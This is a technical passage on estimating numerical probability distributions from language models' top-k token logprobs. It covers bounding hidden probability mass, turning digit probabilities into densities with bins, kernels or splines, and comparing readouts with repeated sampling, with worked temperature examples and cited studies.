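When each answer is a single token, there are two upper limits on the total probability of the admissible answers missing from the list. The first is 1 minus the total probability of all listed tokens, counting words as well as numbers. If the listed numbers total 0.90 and the listed words total 0.06, the missing answers total at most 0.04. The second limit follows from the list being sorted by probability, since no missing token can be more probable than the last one listed. If three admissible answers are missing and the last listed token has probability 0.001, they total at most 0.003. One can use the smaller limit. For answers of several tokens, the same calculation applies at each step, with the result multiplied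 by the probability of the digits so far.

The mean depends on where the hidden answers lie. If the visible answers have mean $\mu_c$ and the hidden ones have mean $\mu_h$, the true mean is

$$\mu=\frac{c\,\mu_c+h\,\mu_h}{c+h}$$

On a scale from $a$ to $b$, $\mu_h$ can be anything from $a$ to $b$, so the true mean can lie anywhere in an interval of width

$$\frac{h(b-a)}{c+h}$$

On a scale from 0 to 100, 90 percent coverage leaves 10 percent of the probability hidden, so the interval for the mean is 10 points wide. If the visible answers average 70, the true mean is between 63 and 73.

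Measures of spread are much more sensitive to omitted tokens. Suppose 95 percent of the probability is on 50 and the other 5 percent, which the list omits, is on 100. Omitting that 5 percent lowers the mean by only 2.5 points but reduces the standard deviation from 10.9 to zero.

The temperature example has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the interface returns two tokens at each position ($k=2$), the list for the first token contains "1" and "2" but omits "9". All the second digits are still visible, so the only admissible answer missing is 9, which has a probability of 0.06.

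| | All answers | $k=2$, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| P(9) | 0.070 | 0 |
| P(18) | 0.233 | 0.250 |
| P(19) | 0.233 | 0.250 |
| P(20) | 0.279 | 0.300 |
| P(21) | 0.186 | 0.200 |
| Mean (°C) | 18.7 | 19.5 |
| Standard deviation (°C) | 2.9 | 1.1 |

The total variation error is only 0.06 / 0.86, or 7 percent. But the rescaled distribution gives a cold day zero probability, and its standard deviation is less than half the correct value. Truncation always removes the least probable tokens, which in a forecast are often the extremes, so it tends to make a model look more certain than it is.

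Someone who saw only the two-token lists wouldn't know that the hidden part was 0.06. The first list adds up to 0.90, which leaves 0.10 unaccounted for. The list after "1" adds up to 0.80, which leaves another 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.10. The hidden valid mass is therefore at most 0.20, and if the permitted range is 0 to 40 degrees, the mean could be anywhere from 15.6 to 23.6.

### How much the top tokens hold

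In *HALT*, Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) measured how much probability the top tokens hold in 12 language models, so they could choose how many logprobs to feed into a small network that detects false statements in a model's output. The last column below converts their shares into the width of the interval for the mean on a scale from 0 to 100, assuming every token, visible or hidden, is a valid number.

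| Tokens in the list | Share of probability | Interval for the mean (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57–65% | 35–43 |
| 5 | 88–98% | 2–12 |
| 10 | 93–99% | 1–7 |
| 15 | 94–99% | 1–6 |
| 20 | 95–99.7% | 0.3–5 |

These shares come from ordinary text, where grammar often leaves only a few plausible next words. A number can be far less predictable. Suppose each integer from 0 to 100 has its own token and the model's distribution is a bell curve in the middle of the scale. If the standard deviation is 5, the top 20 integers hold about 95 percent of the probability. If it is 10, they hold about 68 percent, and rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1 gives a standard deviation of about 5.4, just over half the true value. A list of only five tokens holds about 38 percent even when the standard deviation is 5. The list therefore omits the most probability when the model is most uncertain, which is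 when the distribution is most interesting.

The number of permitted answers matters as much as the length of the list. A scale from 0 to 5 fits easily in a list of 20 tokens. Belem and colleagues offered the models 21 options, the multiples of 5 from 0 to 100, and a list of 20 can hold all but one of them if the models stick to those options. Words and alternative spellings also take up places on the list.

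Truncation is less of a problem for models that write one digit per token. The only candidates at each position are the ten digits, a token that ends the number and a few stray tokens, so the top 20 tokens usually include all of them. However, this requires reading more positions.

### Filling the gap, or leaving it open

Researchers handle the hidden probability in several ways, and the choice affects the result. Suppose the permitted scale is 0 to 100 and the interface lists 20 single-token integers with a coverage of 0.90. The listed integers average 70, with or without weighting by probability, and the last one has a probability of 0.002. The other 81 integers have a combined probability of 0.10.

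| Treatment of the hidden 0.10 | Mean |
|---|---|
| Rescale the visible answers | 70.0 |
| Give each missing integer 0.002, then rescale | 66.2 |
| Add up the visible answers without rescaling | 63.0 |
| Put it in a bin at −1 and treat −1 as an answer | 62.9 |
| Report bounds | 63.0 to 73.0 |

Adding up the visible answers, weighted by their probabilities, without rescaling is a mistake when coverage is low, because it treats the hidden answers as zeros. Freedman and Toni's formula has this flaw. It multiplies each of the five most probable numbers by its probability and adds the results, but doesn't divide by the total probability. In their printed example, the probabilities of 95, 90, 98, 85 and 80 add up to 1.000, so the answer of 94 is correct. The flaw would matter for a flatter distribution.

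It would matter particularly for their test of whether a model's probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to 100 percent. They had built a set of 517 claims whose truth is uncertain, each with a negated version. If coverage were 0.90 for both versions, a perfectly consistent model's probabilities would appear to add up to only 90 percent. Using token probabilities, they found that 75 percent of GPT-4o's pairs missed 100 percent by more than 5 points and 52 percent missed it by more than 15. When they asked GPT-4o to write the percentage instead, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. Truncation alone is unlikely to explain misses that large if most lists were as concentrated as the printed example, but we would need to know the coverage for each claim to say how much truncation contributed.

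Rescaling is the most common remedy, and it assumes that the hidden answers are distributed like the visible ones. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, tested how much the length of the list matters for a rescaled distribution. They recorded the top 50 tokens at every step while a model solved school mathematics problems, and computed an instability score that combines the uncertainty at each step with the change from the previous step. They used the score's peak to predict wrong answers, then recomputed the score from shorter versions of the same lists. For Llama-3.2-1B on 300 problems, prediction accuracy, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.626 with 10 tokens, 0.635 with 20 and 0.657 with 50. On the full set of 1,319 problems, it rose from 0.653 with 20 tokens to 0.665 with 100.

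These differences are small, but the score only has to rank solutions from stable to unstable, and errors that leave a ranking intact can still distort a mean or a standard deviation. Chen and colleagues also repeated one of their main analyses on 100 solutions with the full vocabulary. They warn that when two readouts are compared, rescaling exaggerates the difference between them if their truncated lists have few tokens in common.

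Hiding tokens can make two similar distributions look completely different. Suppose that under one prompt, a model gives the numbers 1 to 5 a probability of 0.11 each and the numbers 6 to 10 a probability of 0.09 each, and that a second prompt reverses these probabilities. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.10. If the interface shows only the five most likely tokens, the first list contains only 1 to 5 and the second only 6 to 10. After each list is rescaled to sum to 1, the distance between them is 1, the maximum possible.

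A more cautious rule is to give each missing answer the smallest probability on the list. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* applies this rule to lists of 20 tokens from five OpenAI models. A missing token can't be more probable than the last one listed, so the rule gives every missing digit the highest probability it could have. The researchers recomputed their results with the missing digits' probabilities set to practically zero, for temperatures from 0.3 to 1.3, and found no practical difference. Their measure of how much ratings vary between personas changed by less than 0.00004 for every model. Their measure of how stable the ratings are for a single persona changed by less than 0.004, while its values range from about 3 to 108 across the study's 15 models at a temperature of 0.1.

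This check is convincing for a scale with six answers, since at most a few digits can be missing and the twentieth token is normally very improbable. It doesn't apply to long scales or short lists. In the table above, the rule adds 0.162 for an actual gap of 0.10. In the temperature example with $k=2$, the last token on the first list is "2", so the rule would give each of the eight missing digits a probability of 0.40, or 3.2 in total. When the added probability is more than a few hundredths, it's better to use the last token only to set an upper limit on the hidden probability.

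The unknown probability can also go in its own bin. Belem and colleagues did this for 20-token lists from ChatGPT, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They had the full probabilities for their open models and could have rescaled them correctly, but they used the extra bin there too so that the two groups were comparable. Even so, the bins differ, because an open model's bin contains only invalid replies, while an OpenAI model's can also contain valid numbers that didn't make the list.

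They labelled the bin "−1", and that value may have been included as a number in the calculations. They compared distributions built from token probabilities with ones built from each model's single most probable answer. For GPT-4, the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the distribution) was 1.15 points with both methods. For GPT-4o, it rose from 3.85 to 39.15 points, compared with 15 for human participants. GPT-4o's average answer on statements with a known truth value also fell by about 20 points.

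Belem and colleagues don't attribute this to the extra bin, but it's a likely cause. They give 101 as the largest possible Wasserstein distance between two of their distributions. That is the distance from −1 to 100, so they treated the bin as the number −1 for at least that measure. If they also included it in the averages, a leftover probability of 0.4 would lower an average of 50 by about 20 points. If the bin held more than a quarter of the probability, the lower quartile would drop to −1 and the interquartile range would grow sharply. A separate bin is a good way to record leftover probability as long as it has a name instead of a number and is left out of means, quantiles and distances.

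The strictest remedy is to discard cases with poor coverage. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) had seven models play games about shared resources to measure how much pre-filling a value in the prompt raises that value's probability. In one game, a player chooses how much to take from a common pool, as a whole number from 0 to 30. The researchers requested five tokens per position and added up the probabilities of the valid answers. They never filled in missing values, and they excluded any case with a total below 0.90 from analyses that need the full distribution.

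With that threshold, the total variation error is at most 0.10, and a mean on the scale from 0 to 30 is uncertain by at most 3 units. Their main measure, the probability of a single number, is safer still. If the number is on the list, its probability is exact whatever else is hidden, unless someone rescales it. If the number isn't on the list, its probability is between zero and that of the last token listed.

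The discarded cases aren't a random selection. Montero-Porras and colleagues point out that a model passes the threshold easily if it puts nearly all its probability on one value, but may fail if it spreads its probability over many. Averages over the remaining cases will therefore make models look more decisive than they are. The loss seems to have been small in this study. A table of results for two of the pre-filled values is missing only 3 of 56 combinations of model, value and wording, because of low coverage or failed calls. A question with a wide spread of reasonable answers would lose many more. Low totals can also come from invalid replies rather than hidden numbers, and the threshold doesn't distinguish between the two.

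Reporting bounds avoids both the guesswork and the selection, and it takes only a few lines of code. The bounds apply to probabilities as well as means. If the visible answers that satisfy some condition have a combined probability of $c_A$, the normalised probability of the condition lies between

$$\frac{c_A}{c+h}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{c_A+h}{c+h}$$

with $h$ at its limit. In the example with $k=2$, the probability of a high of at least 20 degrees is between 0.40 and 0.60, and the correct value is 0.465.

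The digits already written can tighten the bounds. In that example, half of the 0.20 probability that could be hidden comes after the digit "1". Since 18 and 19 are visible, any valid answers in that half must lie between 1 and 17. This narrows the interval for the mean from 15.6–23.6 to 15.7–21.7 degrees. If the bounds are still too wide to be useful, getting probabilities for more tokens or asking a question with fewer possible answers will help more than any method of filling the gap.

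### Why one call shows only one branch

Even with long lists, a single call to a commercial interface may hide most of a distribution. The interface returns alternatives only for each position in the text that the model wrote. Suppose the model writes "18" in the temperature example. The list for the first position contains "1", "2", "9" and the word. The list for the second position contains the tokens that could have followed "1". The interface returns no list of tokens that could have followed "2", because the model didn't write "2".

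If we assume that each answer ends after these digits, this call gives us the probabilities of 9, 18 and 19, which add up to 0.46. Answers starting with "2" have a total probability of at most 0.40, but we don't know how it divides between 20 and 21. More than 46 percent of the valid probability mass is hidden, including that of the most probable answer. We can't find the probability of 20 by multiplying the probability of "2" by that of "0" in the second list, because that list is conditional on "1".

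A second call solves this by starting the reply with "2" and requesting one more token. In general, each branch of the digit tree needs its own call with a forced prefix, but one call is enough if every valid number is a single token. Montero-Porras and colleagues worked with models of both types, and their software checked the tokens in each response to see whether it had to assemble a number from its digits.

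Some services don't let the caller write the beginning of the reply. Montero-Porras and colleagues had to drop one model, Qwen3-235B, because its provider limited forced prefixes. The caller could instead put the prefix in the question, for instance by telling the model that its answer starts with 2, but this changes the question and therefore the probabilities. Repeated sampling can also reach the other branches. A branch that neither method reaches has to count as hidden probability, though its bounds are fairly narrow because every answer in it starts with the same digit.

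### Which models give access

Open models give the most freedom, because whoever runs them can read every logit. Shysheya and colleagues used only open models because, they explain, developers of proprietary models often don't provide the necessary access. Shapiro and colleagues are more optimistic, saying that most modern interfaces return a list of top tokens, usually capped at 20.

The experiments that used token probabilities from proprietary models relied on one company, OpenAI:

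| Study | OpenAI models | Tokens per position |
|---|---|---|
| Belem and colleagues | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), GPT-4, GPT-4o | 20 |
| Freedman and Toni | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | 5 |
| *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions | 20 |
| Montero-Porras and colleagues | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and two smaller versions of GPT-5.4 | 5 |

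OpenAI's models returned logprobs for at most twenty tokens in June 2024, according to Belem and colleagues. Montero-Porras and colleagues requested five in the 2026 experiment, though more may have been available. They left out Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini because they had no access to token logprobs for them, and they warn that their seven models are therefore not a representative sample of the leading ones. The moral questionnaire study included Claude, Gemini and Grok models, but only in the part that used repeated sampling.

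Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before the answer, so the first token after the question belongs to the reasoning and not to the number. Montero-Porras and colleagues switched reasoning off for the GPT models because it would have altered the token probabilities. Their results show that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 return logprobs with reasoning off, but not whether they do with reasoning on.

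When an interface does return logprobs after reasoning, they depend on that particular chain of thought, in which the model has usually already settled on a number. If the reasoning ends with "so about 20 degrees", the token "20" may have a probability of 0.99, even though another run would have ended at 17. The distribution over all answers is an average over many chains of thought, and a longer list of tokens from one run can't replace the other chains.

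## How do probabilities of separate numbers become a smooth density?

A readout produces a list of numbers and their probabilities. In the worked example with tomorrow's high in Celsius, the list has five entries and doesn't include 18.4, although the high could be 18.4 degrees. To score the forecast against a temperature measured in decimals, or compare it with a forecast that is already a density, we have to decide how to spread probability over the values between the entries. The token probabilities don't determine this, so every way of filling the gaps adds an assumption.

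### One bin for each written number

Gruver and colleagues use the simplest construction in LLMTime. With $n$ digits after the point in base $B$, neighbouring written numbers are $B^{-n}$ apart. The $k$-th number stands for the interval from $kB^{-n}$ up to $(k+1)B^{-n}$, and LLMTime spreads its probability $p_k$ evenly over that interval. Dividing by the width gives a density of $p_kB^n$, or in logarithms

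$$\log p(x)=\log p_k+n\log B$$

Suppose "18.4" has probability 0.03. With one decimal in base ten, each bin is 0.1 wide, so the density is 0.03 / 0.1 = 0.3 per degree. The formula gives −3.51 + 2.30 = −1.20, which is the natural logarithm of 0.3.

LLMTime usually rescales a series before writing it out, by subtracting an offset $b$ and dividing by a scale $a$. The density then refers to the rescaled value $x$, and converting it to the original value $z$ takes one more term:

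$$\log p(z)=\log p(x)+\log\left|\frac{dx}{dz}\right|$$

For $x=(z-b)/a$ the extra term is $-\log a$. If electricity demand in megawatts is divided by 1,000 and written with two decimals, and "5.00" has probability 0.02, the density is 2 per rescaled unit, or 0.002 per megawatt. Dividing 0.02 by the bin width of 10 megawatts gives the same answer. Leaving the term out would improve the log score by $\log 1000$, or 6.9, on every question, even though the forecast is unchanged.

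Flat bins can describe very irregular distributions if there are enough of them, and each extra decimal digit multiplies their number by ten. Gruver and colleagues tested this on an exponential distribution, a mixture of a flat and a heavy-tailed distribution, and the heavy-tailed errors of a standard forecasting model on monthly milk data. They trained a small digit-by-digit network on only 200 samples from each. The network matched or beat a single peaked curve (a Laplace distribution), a mixture of bell curves and a histogram with a tuned bin width, as measured by Wasserstein distance. The test shows that strings of digits can represent such shapes. Because the network was trained on samples from each distribution, the test doesn't show whether a general language model gets the shape right from a prompt.

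More digits aren't always better. Song and Bahri (2025), in *Decoding-based Regression*, analyse a network that writes numbers between 0 and 1 in binary and learns from $N$ examples of a smooth density $f$. With $k$ binary digits, and so $2^k$ bins, the expected squared error, added up over the range, is approximately

$$\frac{2^{-2k}}{12}\int_0^1 f'(y)^2\,dy+\frac{2^k}{N}$$

The first term is the error from treating the density as constant within each bin. It shrinks fourfold with each added binary digit, or a hundredfold with each added decimal digit. The second term is noise, which grows as the bins get finer because each one holds fewer examples. For a bell curve cut off at 0 and 1, with 16,384 examples, the best choice was about five binary digits, or 32 bins, each an eighth of a standard deviation wide.

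The same formula applies to a histogram of $N$ samples from a language model. A readout has no $N$, but a looser version of the trade-off remains, because the probabilities of the third decimal are only worth reading if the model has learned something about that digit. Song and Bahri's network did better than the formula predicts when it had few examples and many digits, and they suggest that it tends to learn smooth distributions.

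### Which interval "18" stands for

LLMTime's bins start at the written number, so "18" covers everything from 18 up to 19. This is correct for truncated numbers, such as ages in completed years. But weather stations round temperatures to the nearest degree, so "18" covers 17.5 to 18.5. In *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026) treat their training data as rounded, so a measurement reported as 1.2 means a value from 1.15 up to 1.25.

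Starting each bin at the written number, instead of centring it there, raises the mean by half a bin, from 18.7 to 19.2 degrees in the worked example. With flat bins, it also raises the probability that the high exceeds 20.0 degrees from 33 to 47 percent, because the bin for "20" lies half above the threshold when centred and wholly above it when it starts at 20.

If a negative number has been cut off, its bin extends below it. For example, "−1.2" is the beginning of "−1.23", so its bin runs from −1.3 to −1.2. Centred bins work the same way on both sides of zero, which is another reason to prefer them unless the quantity is known to be cut off.

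Requeima and colleagues also start their bins at the written number, although they rounded the data in their synthetic tests to two decimals. The resulting shift of 0.005 is small compared with the noise they added, which had a standard deviation of 0.05. With whole numbers, the shift would matter. They concede that the probability of writing "12" need not match that of the interval from 12 to 13, and rounding is one likely reason. In data rounded to whole numbers, 12.7 appears as 13, and a model that continues such data will also put the probability of 12.7 on "13". Their comparison with 1,000 samples can't detect this because they sorted the samples into the same bins, so it confirms the probabilities of the strings but not which interval each string represents.

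If a model mixes levels of precision, the bins overlap. Spithourakis and Riedel handle this in one of their models by treating the number of decimals, $r$, as random too. The model has a smooth density with cumulative distribution function $F$, and the probability of writing the value $v$ with $r$ decimals is

$$p(r)\,\big[F(v+\epsilon_r)-F(v-\epsilon_r)\big],\qquad \epsilon_r=0.5\times10^{-r}$$

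"18" and "18.0" have the same value but stand for intervals of different widths. To get a density, we divide each string's probability by the width of its bin and add the densities where bins overlap. If "18" has probability 0.30 and "18.2" has 0.05, the density at 18.2 is 0.30 / 1 + 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.80 per degree.

Bin width also affects comparisons between methods. Shysheya and colleagues tested JoLT, their method for predicting entries in data tables, by forecasting the silver and gold medal counts of ten countries at the 2024 Olympics. They treated the counts as continuous and chose bins about as wide as those of TabPFN, the rival method. JoLT's log score for the two counts together was 1.87, against 5.89 for TabPFN (lower is better). Halving a bin's width doubles the density for the same probability, so a mismatch in width can produce such a gap by itself. JoLT's bins would have had to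 be about 7.5 times too narrow for both counts to produce this one, so the widths only needed to match roughly.

### Smoothing with a kernel

Flat bins give a curve with steps. To get a smooth one, we can replace each number with a small bell curve (a Gaussian kernel) centred on it and add them up:

$$f(x)=\sum_i m_i\,\frac{1}{h}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{x-v_i}{h}\right)$$

Here $v_i$ is a written number, $m_i$ is its normalised probability, $\varphi$ is the standard bell curve, and $h$ is the bandwidth, the standard deviation of each small curve. The usual formula, as in *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025), gives every data point equal weight. A readout instead weights each number by its probability $m_i$.

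Smoothing leaves the mean alone and adds exactly $h^2$ to the variance. A draw from the smoothed curve is a draw $V$ from the readout plus an independent error $hZ$, where $Z$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and the variances of independent quantities add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(V+hZ)=\mathrm{Var}(V)+h^2$$

In the worked example, a bandwidth of 1 degree raises the variance from 8.15 to 9.15 and the standard deviation from 2.86 to 3.03. A flat centred bin is also a kernel, shaped like a box. A box 1 degree wide adds only 1/12 to the variance, which makes the standard deviation 2.87.

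Standard rules for choosing the bandwidth don't apply to readouts. A popular one sets $h=1.06\,\sigma n^{-1/5}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $n$ the number of data points. The bandwidth shrinks as $n$ grows because a larger sample has less random noise to smooth away. A readout has no sampling noise and no $n$. The cold-front forecast for Chicago lists six values, with peaks at 48 and 66°F. Using 6 for $n$ gives a bandwidth of about 6.6 degrees, and the smoothed curve puts 40 percent of the probability between 49.5 and 64.5°F, where the forecast had none. With a bandwidth of 0.5 degrees, it puts 4 percent there.

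It makes more sense to base the bandwidth $h$ on the spacing of the written numbers. For a run of equally probable numbers, a bandwidth of half the spacing leaves ripples of only 1.4 percent around the average height, while a quarter of the spacing leaves ripples of 58 percent. Smoothing also raises the variance, but if $h$ is at most 0.3 standard deviations, the standard deviation rises by less than 5 percent. A bandwidth can be at least half the spacing and still meet this limit only if the standard deviation is at least 1.7 times the spacing. If it's smaller, the list is too coarse to smooth, and the remedy is to ask the model for another decimal place. Someone with resolved questions can instead pick the bandwidth with the best log score on half of them and check it on the rest.

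These limits protect the overall spread but not every feature. For their two-peaked test of Llama-3-70B, Requeima and colleagues generated data from the formula

$$y=\frac{0.05}{1+e^{-x}}+0.02x+\epsilon_1(0.02x+0.08)+0.03\,\epsilon_2$$

where $\epsilon_1$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and $\epsilon_2$ is standard normal noise. The data follow two branches that move apart as $x$ grows. At $x=0$ the true branches are only 0.08 apart, with a standard deviation of 0.03 each. Two equal bell curves merge into one peak when the distance between them is no more than twice their standard deviation, so a bandwidth of 0.027 would be enough to erase the second peak there. The upper limit of 0.3 standard deviations is stricter, and would allow only about 0.015.

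### Hard limits and logarithmic scales

A Gaussian kernel extends forever in both directions, but many quantities are bounded. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* uses a standard Gaussian kernel on token probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, and plots the curve only within that range. A kernel centered at 0.98 with a bandwidth of 0.05 has about a third of its area above 1. Ending the plot at 1 leaves out this area, so the visible curve is too low near the limit and encloses less than 100 percent of the probability.

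Rescaling the visible part to 1 spreads the lost probability over the whole curve instead of returning it to the values near the limit. Suppose a rainfall forecast gives values just above zero a probability of 0.40 and much larger values the other 0.60. Smoothing puts half of the 0.40 below zero. After rescaling, the small values have 0.20 / 0.80, or 25 percent, and the large ones have 75 percent. Reflecting the curve at zero works better, because it adds the density at $-x$ to the density at $x$ and the small values keep their 40 percent. Reflection pulls the mean slightly away from zero, and the rule about adding $h^2$ no longer holds exactly. If "0" means no rain, its probability should stay as a separate spike at zero, with only the positive amounts smoothed.

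Bins at the limits of a scale also need adjusting. On a scale that ends at 100, the bin centred on "100" is cut off and runs only from 99.5 to 100, so its density is its probability divided by 0.5.

For positive quantities that span several orders of magnitude, such as company revenues, no single bandwidth suits both ends of the range. Smoothing the logarithms solves this. If $g$ is the smoothed density of $\log x$, the density of $x$ is $g(\log x)/x$, by the same change of variables that LLMTime uses. A bandwidth of 0.1 is then roughly 10 percent of the value. This method puts no probability on negative values, but smoothing with bandwidth $h$ multiplies the mean by $e^{h^2/2}$, an increase of 13 percent when $h = 0.5$.

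The bins should also be wider for larger numbers. Song and Bahri do this by writing each number as a sign, an exponent and a fixed number of leading digits, so a bin's width depends on the power of ten. In this format, a tiny probability of a wrong exponent can badly distort the mean, since a probability of 0.0001 on a value of one million adds 100 to it. The median barely moves, so it's the safer summary when the values span a wide range.

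### A curve through the cumulative probabilities

Another approach starts from the probability that the answer is at or below each bin edge. In the worked example with centred bins these are:

| Edge (°C) | 8.5 | 9.5 | 17.5 | 18.5 | 19.5 | 20.5 | 21.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability below | 0 | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.302 | 0.535 | 0.814 | 1 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives flat bins again. The slope of a smooth curve through the same points changes gradually, and that slope is the density. The curve must never fall, because a falling cumulative curve means a negative density. Ordinary cubic splines can overshoot and dip, so the curve needs to be a monotone cubic spline, which most numerical software includes.

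Yan and colleagues show how to compute cumulative probabilities without listing all the numbers. On a two-digit scale with leading zeros, a number is below 37 if its first digit is 0, 1 or 2, or if its first digit is 3 and its second is less than 7. Computing that probability therefore requires only two next-digit distributions. For an interval among a million six-digit values, twelve are enough, six for each endpoint. The calculation requires that all numbers have the same number of digits and that the probabilities of the possible next digits sum to one at each step.

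A monotone curve preserves the exact probability of every bin and keeps real gaps, such as the one between 9.5 and 17.5 degrees. But it has no tails, because it stops at the outermost edges. It also adds no information about how probability is spread within a bin. As Yan and colleagues note about training data, reports rounded to fixed bins that don't overlap determine only the total probability of each bin. The smooth curve and the straight lines therefore fit a readout equally well.

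### Fitting a named family

The last option is to choose a family such as the normal distribution and find the member closest to the readout, most simply by matching the mean and standard deviation. The result is two numbers that are easy to store and to use in further calculations. The worked example shows the price:

| Method | Up to 9.5 °C | 9.5 to 17.5 °C | 17.5 to 21.5 °C | Above 21.5 °C | Standard deviation |
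|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat centred bins | 7.0% | 0% | 93.0% | 0% | 2.87 |
| Kernel, $h=0.5$ | 5.9% | 4.8% | 86.3% | 3.0% | 2.90 |
| Kernel, $h=1$ | 4.8% | 11.1% | 76.4% | 7.8% | 3.03 |
| Normal distribution | 0.1% | 33.4% | 50.0% | 16.5% | 2.86 |

The normal distribution has the right standard deviation but the wrong density nearly everywhere. It makes a cold day more than a hundred times less probable and puts a third of the probability in the gap. A monotone curve would give the same four percentages as the flat bins.

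Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, train small networks to predict a language model's distribution from its internal activations. They rule out parametric families because the distribution may have several peaks. Their networks predict seven quantiles, from 2.5 to 97.5 percent, instead of a mean and a variance. Quantiles can describe a distribution of any shape, though seven of them can still miss a narrow gap.

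A mixture of several bell curves is more flexible, but it beats writing out digits on only some data sets. Song and Bahri compared networks that write digits with networks that output the parameters of such a mixture, using the average log score on real data sets (lower is better). The mixture did better on some, such as wine quality, with 0.05 against 0.21 or more. But it scored 7.49 on a robot arm data set where the digit networks scored below 0.2, and the digit networks stayed below 0.7 on every data set. Spithourakis and Riedel found that a smooth mixture predicted the numbers in hospital records better than digits did, with a perplexity of 226 against 263, but did worse on scientific papers, at 683 against 520. All these networks were trained for their output format, so the results bear only indirectly on fitting a curve to a finished readout. They do suggest that a smooth family helps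 when the numbers measure similar things and hurts when they are of many unrelated kinds.

A family of distributions has one advantage over bins, which is that it gives every outcome some probability. With flat bins or a monotone curve, an outcome just past the last edge gets an infinite log score. Mixing 99 percent of the readout with 1 percent of a very wide bell curve avoids this without giving up the shape, and worsens the log score by at most 0.01 on any question.

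### When to leave the numbers alone

Smoothing is useful only if someone needs the density between the written numbers. For a bet that the high temperature will be 82 or 83°F, you only need to add two probabilities, and smoothing would move some of that total into neighbouring bins. Ratings, medals and other counts don't need smoothing either, unless a comparison with a continuous method requires a density.

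When a density is needed, a good test is to recompute it at half and at twice the original bandwidth. If the conclusion changes, the unsmoothed probabilities should be reported instead. A second peak that appears only at some bandwidths is especially suspect, as is a single peak that splits in two when the bandwidth is reduced slightly.

Spikes at favourite numbers are harder to handle. Models favour certain numbers out of habit, and Ansari found that instruction tuning sharpens these preferences. A kernel spreads a spike at 50 over 49 and 51 but leaves the total probability near 50 almost unchanged, so the model's habit of writing "50" looks like a forecast of values around 50. A monotone curve keeps the spike visible as a bump, and a normal distribution absorbs it into the mean and the spread. None of these methods corrects the habit, and anyone who wants to study it needs the original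 list of probabilities.

Smoothing can also hide missing data. If an interface leaves out some numbers, a kernel fills the gaps with probability from the visible numbers nearby, so the curve looks complete. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* sets a minimum coverage of 0.90, which is a sensible condition for drawing a curve.

### Several quantities at once

Forecasts often concern several numbers, such as tomorrow's highs in Chicago and Milwaukee. The simplest method asks about each city separately and multiplies the probabilities, which treats the answers as independent. The alternative is a chain: the software reads the distribution for Chicago, writes a Chicago value into the prompt and then reads the distribution for Milwaukee. With two quantities,

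$$P(y_1,y_2)=P(y_1)\,P(y_2\mid y_1)$$

Suppose Chicago and Milwaukee each have a 40 percent chance of a high of 48 degrees and a 60 percent chance of 66, depending on when the cold front arrives. If the two highs are independent, the chance that both cities are cold is 16 percent. If a cold day in Chicago raises Milwaukee's chance of a cold day to 90 percent, multiplying 40 percent by 90 percent gives a 36 percent chance that both are cold. The standard deviation of the sum of the two highs then rises from 12.5 to 16.9 degrees, which matters to a power company that supplies both cities.

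Requeima and colleagues compared the two methods on three synthetic functions with three models. When they sorted the examples in the prompt so that the most relevant came last, the chain improved the average log score per predicted point by 0.17 to 1.06 in all nine combinations of function and model. It improved the description of the uncertainty but barely changed the best guess, as the typical error of the median prediction changed by at most 0.009. Part of the gain arises because scoring a chain involves inserting the true value of each earlier quantity before reading the next, so later predictions are based on more data.

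The drawback of conditioning one prediction on another is that the answer depends on the order, which isn't a problem with independent predictions. Suppose the software queries the model about Milwaukee first and gets a 45 percent chance of a cold day, then 70 percent for Chicago given a cold Milwaukee. The chance that both are cold is now 31.5 percent, instead of the 36 percent it got by starting with Chicago. A proper joint distribution can't have two values for the same event, but nothing in a language model's training forces the two products to agree.

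To see how much the order matters, Requeima and colleagues ran the chain in ten random orders. Every order had a better log score than independent predictions, and the differences between orders were small. Starting with the points closest to the known data did at least about as well as a random order. Requeima and colleagues conclude that users must choose between a valid statistical process and better predictions. With two or three quantities, a compromise is to compute the chain in every order and average the results. The spread between orders also shows how inconsistent the model is. Ten quantities have too many possible orders for this to work.

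JoLT extends the chain to tables that mix numbers and categories. Shysheya and colleagues gave it 89 films from 2024 as examples, then tested it on 99 later films by predicting each film's rating and which of eight genres it belonged to. JoLT and TabPFN had the same average error on the rating, 1.09 points. JoLT was much better at the genres because it could use the film's title. Its joint log score was 4.02, against 5.59 for TabPFN. This score adds the log density of the rating to the log probabilities of the genres, so its size depends on the rating's unit, and only the difference between methods is meaningful.

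Shysheya and colleagues acknowledge that JoLT's distributions depend on the order of the columns. When they use it to fill in missing entries, the order changes from row to row, because the software moves each row's missing columns to the end. Two countries with different gaps in their medal data are therefore predicted using different column orders, which may imply different relationships between gold and silver medals.

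## How does the readout compare with drawing samples?

Repeated sampling and a readout measure the same distribution only if the sampling settings match the readout's. The comparison also changes if the model reasons before it answers.

### When the two agree

In the worked example with tomorrow's high in Celsius, the valid answers have a total probability $V$ of 0.86. Suppose the software draws every token at temperature 1 from the full vocabulary. It then writes the number $s$ with probability $P(s)$, the same product that the readout computes. If a reply is invalid, the software discards it and asks again. The first valid reply can come after no invalid replies, after one, after two and so on, so the probability that it is $s$ is

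$$P(s)+(1-V)P(s)+(1-V)^2P(s)+\dots=\frac{P(s)}{V}$$

This is the globally normalised readout. For 18 it equals 0.20 / 0.86, or 0.233. The share of 18s among valid replies converges to that value as the sample grows. The replies have to come from separate calls, because numbers a model lists in a single reply depend on each other.

### Settings that break the agreement

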